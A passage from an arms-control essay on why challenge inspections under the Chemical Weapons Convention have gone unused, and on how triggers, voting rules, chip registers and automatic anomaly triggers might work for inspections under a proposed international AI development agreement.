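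Less drastic alternatives were available in every case, and for minor breaches they were clearly better. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing. Trapp explains that the OPCW avoided calling such cases non-compliance and offered legal and technical help. Many governments had simply underestimated the paperwork, and a challenge inspection would have been an unreasonable response to a small country that had no official to fill in the forms.

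In the more serious cases, the alternatives let governments act without taking the largest risks. The Syrian missions operated under the authority of the OPCW or the UN, so no single government had to risk making an accusation that proved wrong. Technical assistance needed only Ukraine's consent. Members could always point to a procedure already under way, even if it could not reach the suspected stockpile. According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have also argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union rejects this reading, and the treaty text supports the EU, but an accuser would still have to expect the argument.

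The last explanation is fear of setting a precedent. The first request will attract enormous press attention, and the workshop expected the first inspection to influence all later ones. If the inspectors handled it badly, they could damage the procedure for everyone. This fear helps explain why the restraint has lasted, though not why nobody made a request in 1997, when there was no long record of restraint to break. By 2002 the workshop already thought it impossible to describe challenge inspections as a normal part of verification, and each further year has made a request look more like an emergency measure.

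Of the six reasons, the risk of finding nothing and the availability of easier alternatives fit the Syrian and Ukrainian cases best, while the need to protect sources fits Iran. The first two also reinforce each other, because a government that doubts inspectors will find anything has more reason to prefer a procedure that doesn't require it to make the accusation itself.

The council's vote explains little about why the right has gone unused. No request has reached a vote, even though the red-light filter favours the requesting state. The filter may also discourage requests slightly, because a state that requests an inspection could not easily block one requested against it in return.

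### Deterrence or disuse

The right to a challenge inspection may deter violations even if no one uses it. A government planning a secret nerve agent plant must consider that any other member could demand an inspection at short notice, and that its friends on the council would almost certainly fail to prevent it. It might give up the plan, or settle for something smaller and less dangerous. Bolton described challenge inspections as a deterrent in 2002, and we would expect few requests if the deterrent worked. Greengarden argues instead that the procedure will deter no one unless members show they are willing to use it.

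Both views depend on how likely a cheat thinks a request is. Let q be that probability, d the chance that inspectors then find the violation, L the loss from being caught and G the gain from cheating. The right deters a cheat if

q × d × L > G.

If L is 100, G is 5 and d is one half, q has to exceed 10 per cent. A cheat could estimate q from experience using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n serious accusations without a request, the rule gives 1/(n + 2). After nine, the estimate is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the right no longer deters this cheat. The rule treats all accusations alike, while a real government would look more closely at who its accusers were. But the example shows how deterrence can weaken even though the treaty has not changed.

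Syria is the clearest case of the right failing to deter a violation. It kept undeclared bombs and rockets after joining the convention and used chemical weapons many times. But one failure doesn't show that the right deters nobody, particularly as Assad was fighting for survival and had Russia's support. He also apparently made a habit of scattering chemicals among civilian buildings, perhaps as a precaution against inspectors. If so, the threat of inspection made his programme harder to run, but he had at least as much reason to fear air strikes.

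Some kinds of evidence could help to separate the two readings:

| Evidence | Would suggest deterrence | Would suggest disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Papers of a fallen government | Officials moved, reduced or cancelled work because they expected a challenge inspection | Officials ignored the possibility |
| Private warnings | Suspected states correct declarations or open sites once an accuser mentions a request | They react as they would to any other complaint |
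| Violations over time | Secret production stays rare although accusations lead to no requests | Secret production becomes more common |
| Preparations at sensitive sites | Governments keep rehearsing how to receive inspectors | They let the rehearsals lapse |

If the documents Syria has handed over include planning papers, they could show whether Assad's officials ever worried about a challenge inspection. Investigators have understandably been more interested in finding the weapons and the people responsible.

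The alleged attacks in Ukraine are less helpful here because soldiers who drop tear gas from drones are not hiding a factory, and exposure is a weak threat to a government that already faces public accusations and sanctions. The alleged attacks might still suggest that respect for the convention is declining, and Britain told the conference that the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since the convention was signed.

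### Making requests ordinary

The participants in the 2002 workshop agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the convention. Frequent requests would make each one less of an insult, and inspectors would gain experience. Some participants wanted to lower the evidence and political support that governments thought they needed to request one, though they expected many members to object.

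They also asked whether a state should make a request merely to test the procedure and restore its credibility. Article IX allows inspections only to clarify possible non-compliance, so a government that openly admitted it suspected nothing would risk a finding of abuse. It could avoid this by raising a real but minor doubt, such as whether a plant in a friendly country should have appeared in that country's declaration. The two governments could discuss the matter beforehand, and the inspected state could publicly welcome the team. But Tucker's workshop recommended private talks for minor doubts, so such a request would use a heavier procedure than the problem strictly required.

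Practice inspections avoid the legal difficulty. By 2002 at least eight countries had held them, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States, and OPCW staff had taken part in some. They exposed problems that are hard to foresee. In Brazil some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. At a commercial chemical plant, the exercise coincided with a change of shift, and the team could not check the dozens of vehicles that drove out. The OPCW ran a further exercise in 2011.

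An exercise cannot accustom governments to accusing each other, because the host has agreed to take part, no one's reputation depends on the result, and the council does not have to decide anything. A low-stakes request would at least start the real 12-hour clock and bring the council's members to a meeting with instructions from their capitals.

Funding is a smaller obstacle, and one that members could remove fairly easily. In 2002 the OPCW's budget had no separate item for challenge inspections, so each one would have reduced the number of routine inspections. Workshop participants suggested a contingency fund. They also discussed transport, since the secretariat had no aircraft and had found charter flights too expensive. In the workshop's scenario, 30 inspectors had to reach the country on two airlines that could each take ten of them per flight. The participants recommended sending a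 small advance team to start watching the site, because the inspection would lose much of its credibility if the inspectors arrived late.

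## Triggers and voting rules for an AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on "superintelligence" and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

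These commitments do not include inspections. Researchers outside government wrote the detailed proposals for challenge inspections. They borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not adopt its voting rule.

### Two draft treaties

Both drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The first draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article III of that draft sets up an agency with an executive council, and Article X covers challenge inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a reworked version.

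| | The book's treaty | The November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A party's request or the agency's own analysis | The same |
| Evidence | "Credible information about dangerous AI activities" | The same |
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Initially the United States and China |
| Vote | Majority | Consensus |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | The same |
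| Inspectors | Agency officials whom both states accept | Inspectors whom both states accept |
| Limit | 20 inspections a year in each party's territory | The same |

The trigger is broader than in the two existing treaties, where only a member state can request an inspection. Here the agency's analysts can take a suspicion to the council themselves, so no government has to make the accusation. An employee of a secret project could also report it to the agency, and both drafts promise such whistleblowers protection and asylum.

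Neither draft defines "credible information". The phrase sounds stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's "all appropriate information", but the council would decide what is credible. The November draft settles a question the test ban treaty left open by defining national technical means to include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, so a government could rely on intercepted messages. The accused state could still invoke the condition about international law, which is the same as in the test ban treaty.

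The book's treaty is unclear about how large a majority it requires. *Article X* requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which means 8 of 15. But *Article III* specifies only "a majority", and lets a majority of those present and voting decide when the council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours. If that rule covers inspections, six votes would always be enough in a meeting of ten, the quorum, and abstentions could lower that number. On either reading, the five permanent members have one vote each and no veto.

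Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. The council must approve every inspection by consensus, and neither the article on the council nor the one on inspections bars the inspected state from voting. Either power can also veto an inspection of a friendly third state. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they dropped its red-light filter.

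Excluding the two states in the dispute, as that convention does, would not solve the problem. If the United States accused China, a council of two would have nobody left to vote. Scher and colleagues allow for more members later, but under a consensus rule each new member could also block an inspection. The limit of 20 inspections a year also does little for the two founders, since each can already refuse every inspection.

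Both drafts contain another possible veto, because the inspected state has to accept the inspectors. The organisation is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but a state could approve very few, or object to everyone with the relevant expertise. The parties could avoid this by fixing the lists in advance and forbidding changes after a request arrives. They would also need a rule for inspections that start from the agency's own analysis, when there is no requesting state to approve the inspectors.

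### How AI differs from chemical and nuclear weapons

Few states and companies could seriously violate an AI agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. He noted that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This makes chips easier to track than nuclear equipment.

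Voting on challenge inspections would be harder under an AI agreement because the most likely suspects are great powers with permanent seats, many trading partners, and allies to protect. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a party at all. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and open to challenge inspections, as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

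The secrets at an AI site are also easier to steal. A rival that copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, can run the model on its own chips the same day, whereas learning how a chemical plant works still leaves the rival having to build one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

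Inspectors may themselves be a risk, because one who understands a training cluster well enough to judge it could earn several times as much from a competitor of the company they have just inspected. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

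Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian purpose, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The November draft avoids part of this problem by requiring states to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster above that limit breaks the agreement whatever it computes, so inspectors at an undeclared site only have to count the chips.

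Declared sites are harder to inspect, because inspectors must find out what the chips have been doing. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies. Those sites are also obvious places to hide a banned training run.

Digital evidence can disappear within hours. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it abroad in under three minutes. The operator can then erase the logs. Both drafts allow officials to search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access, which is more than chemical weapons inspectors may do, but these searches can't stop a file from being sent over the network. The chips are much harder to remove. Five thousand of them fill 625 servers of eight chips each, so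 even if the model is gone, an inspector who arrives a day late will probably still find the cluster.

The limits would need frequent revision as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do two years from now what takes 144 today. Their draft therefore bans some research on algorithms and lets the director-general tighten the limits immediately for 30 days. Keeping the tighter limits for longer requires the council's agreement. An inspection request could therefore concern a cluster that was lawful a week earlier.

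### Evidence that other states can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed, describes six ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Much of the hardware still needs development, and a sensor helps only where the host has let somebody install it. Governments would have to rely mostly on informants and on what they can observe from outside to find an undeclared data centre.

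| Evidence | What it could show | How far other states can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | A building uses more electricity than its stated purpose needs | They can look for waste heat by satellite, but the accused state controls the grid's records |
| Chip records | Chips left a factory but appear at no declared site | Well, if manufacturers abroad hold the records; poorly, if the accused state makes its own chips |
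| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines | Easily, because they can buy commercial images |
| Whistleblowers | Where the site is, what it is for and who works there | Partly; they can look for the building, but questioning the witness may expose him or her |
| Secret intelligence | Intercepted messages or stolen files about the training run | Hardly at all, unless the accuser reveals its methods |

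Power use and satellite images could fail to reveal a banned training run. Belfield argues that large training runs are visible, but his argument relies on enormous sites, such as a possible 5-gigawatt data centre in 2030. The November draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 20 times that many. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips could exceed the limit within a week. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses 7 megawatts, about 1/700 of the power in Belfield's example. In satellite images, it could look like a factory or an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement to stronger evidence.

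Chip records are probably the best evidence that states can share. Under the November draft, each state gives the organisation a register of its large clusters, with serial numbers where available. The state updates the register at least every 90 days and announces transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors could compare the registers with manufacturers' sales. But a state that diverted chips just after an update might hide the gap for three months, and a state with its own chip industry could leave some chips out of the records from the start.

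Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, but a government can choose them carefully and threaten their families. National intelligence may find what the other methods miss, though Baker and colleagues call it "harder for third parties to verify".

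Both drafts also forbid states to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal activities from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in bilateral treaties, although Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the test ban treaty. A ban on concealment could help an accuser that cannot prove what is inside a building but can show that the owner has taken elaborate steps to hide the heat it gives off.

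### Automatic triggers

Under the Uppsala proposal, published by Andersson Sundén and colleagues in June 2026, an anomaly in monitoring data would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteered. An anomaly could be, for example, a large load on the grid with no declared data centre nearby.

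Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. This explains only part of the lack of requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the argument is stronger for AI, where the violator may itself be a great power. They do not specify whether the trigger, which would start an inspection without an accusation, would also bypass a council vote. If it didn't, the suspected state's allies could still stop the inspection.

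The main objection is false alarms. Suppose the network watches 2,000 sites, two of which break the rules. If it flags 90 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of innocent sites each year, it will produce about 1.8 correct alarms and 20 false ones. Only 8 per cent of alarms will be correct, which is below the 10 per cent needed to justify an inspection if missing a violation is nine times as harmful as inspecting needlessly. If the network ran a fresh test of each site every week with the same error rates, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year.

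Requiring a second signal, such as a gap in the chip records alongside the unusual power use, would reduce false alarms. If such a gap appears at 70 per cent of the violators already flagged but only 5 per cent of the innocent sites, the network will produce about 1.3 correct alarms and one false one. More than half the alarms would then be correct, but the network would catch only 63 per cent of violators instead of 90. The improvement would be smaller if one innocent cause, such as a company quickly expanding a lawful site, could produce both signals.

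An alarm could also lead to a request for an explanation before an inspection. The November draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, which is too slow for a training run that may last less than a week. A 12-hour deadline would give an innocent operator enough time to produce a contract or invite a visit.

Someone would still have to define an anomaly for an automatic trigger, and governments would probably fight over the definition as hard as they fight over votes. But they would have to settle the threshold before they knew whom it would affect. An automatic trigger would also give an AI agency some of the power to judge suspicious events, which the negotiators of the test ban treaty refused to give their secretariat.

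A cheat could also study the threshold for automatic inspections and stay below it, for instance by generating electricity off the grid. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sensibly let states request inspections as well, because a cheat cannot know what other governments have seen.

### An undeclared data centre under five rules

Suppose a state has an undeclared data centre with 5,000 H100s, and another state suspects it of a training run of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieve half that rate, the run takes

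10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 404,000 seconds,

or about 112 hours. The accuser files its request 48 hours after the run began, so 64 hours remain.

The accusing and accused states both sit on a council of 15 and may vote. Seven members, including the accuser, favour an inspection, five oppose it and three abstain. The threshold of 12 votes is three quarters of 15, rounded up. The council first spends 24 hours seeking consensus if it is holding a green-light vote, as in the book's treaty, and has 12 hours if it is applying a red-light filter, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused state must give access within 24 hours of the decision, as in both drafts.

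| Rule | Result | Time from request to access | Who can block the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No inspection | None; at least 24 hours if everyone agreed | Any member, including the accused state |
| 8 of 15 in favour | No inspection, by one vote | Up to 48 hours | Eight members that do not vote for it |
| 12 of 15 needed to stop it | Inspection | Up to 36 hours | Twelve members that vote against it |
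| Quota with no vote | Inspection | Up to 24 hours | Nobody, until the quota runs out |
| Graded rule, shared monitoring data | Inspection | Up to 36 hours | Twelve members that vote against it |
| Graded rule, secret intelligence alone | No inspection, by one vote | Up to 48 hours | Eight members that do not vote for it |

The book's treaty is unclear about what counts as a majority. In this case, the request fails if a majority means 8 of 15, but passes by 7 votes to 5 if it means a majority of those present and voting.

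Every inspection that went ahead would reach the site before the training run ended. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, however, inspectors could wait 120 hours for access, and the run would have ended more than two days earlier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that detecting a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The inspectors could still prove that the cluster existed, but another copy of the model might be anywhere.

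### Objections to the five rules

A consensus rule lets a state suspected of a violation block its own inspection. Defenders of the rule can argue that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign anything stricter. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American security official, who thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Scher and colleagues also propose other ways for the two powers to check each other, such as inspectors who must approve medium-sized training runs in person and separate intelligence efforts that receive all the organisation's data.

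A veto would also attract suspicion, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. But a government might refuse because the building contains military secrets, and a guilty one would probably prefer suspicion to proof. The two powers also don't need a consensus rule to keep their agreement bilateral. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and neither side had to get the other's consent to each one through a council.

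The rule of 8 in 15 removes the veto, and its threshold of 53 per cent is slightly lower than the test ban treaty's 59 per cent. But undecided governments still help the accused. If China were the suspect and Russia supported it, six other members could block the inspection by abstaining. Supporters of the rule can argue that a great power will not open its data centres unless at least half of a balanced council finds the evidence serious. This demand is reasonable when members can examine the evidence themselves, but it works badly when most of them have no AI industry and no experts to advise them.

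A red-light filter of 12 votes has the opposite weakness. A rival could obtain an inspection with a thin pretext and three sympathetic governments, and the theft of a leading model might do more damage than anything the inspectors were likely to find. A red-light filter would therefore need to limit what inspectors see first. At a suspected undeclared site, they could begin by counting the chips and checking how they are connected, without touching any storage device. They would leave if they found 16 H100s or fewer, and examine the logs only if the cluster were larger. Both drafts require inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but neither version of *Article X* includes such a sequence.

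If an agreement sets a quota for inspections, its size becomes the political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists had not proposed either figure. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

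Even 20 inspections may not be enough to find a hidden cluster. If one of 200 suspicious buildings contains it and the inspectors pick 20 at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The inspected state's friends could also use up the quota, as with the European quotas, unless each requesting state had its own limit. For two rivals with good intelligence, these drawbacks are minor compared with being able to inspect a site without accusing anyone or asking a council.

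Under the graded rule, as in Australia's 1996 draft of the test ban treaty, the vote required depends on the evidence. The rule works less well for hidden sites, because shared monitoring mostly covers declared ones. A request to inspect a hidden site may therefore face a harder vote than a dispute over a declared site, even though it has the greater need for a quick inspection.

A partial solution is to treat any evidence that other states can check as shared, such as a satellite image that anyone can buy or a discrepancy between a manufacturer's sales and a state's register. An accuser could still use a secret source to find such evidence, as under the test ban treaty. In the example, a gap of 5,000 chips in the records would let the same seven supporters secure an inspection that would otherwise be refused. The treaty should list the qualifying types of data in advance to limit disputes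 over classification.

### Whether better verification exposes more secrets

Daley, a Canadian professor of AI, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the data that show compliance also reveal secrets, and better analysis extracts more information about both. This objection applies to all five rules and to automatic triggers.

He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state must also consider what a rival could infer later by analysing the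 stored data with more capable AI.

A state that fears this will release less data. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the fear worse. Politicians who oppose the agreement can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Daley compares this with the debate over a nuclear test ban, when opponents stressed that a state might muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but nobody could say from the science alone how much of that risk was acceptable.

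His proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley cites work that has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a determined state. He also wants joint tests of monitoring systems before governments settle their negotiating positions. The experts who prepared the test ban's monitoring network spent two decades on such tests, which is far too long for AI.

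The objection is strongest against continuous monitoring, which builds up a record that a rival can reanalyse for years, and weaker against a challenge inspection that begins by counting the chips at one building, since the count reveals little else. A usable right to such inspections might therefore let states rely less on continuous monitoring. They would still need some, because without shared data an accuser would depend on secret intelligence, which is the hardest evidence to put before a council.

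Daley's argument also assumes that neither power believes a small lead in the race would bring lasting dominance. If the leader did believe that, it would have little reason to accept any monitoring, whatever the voting rule.
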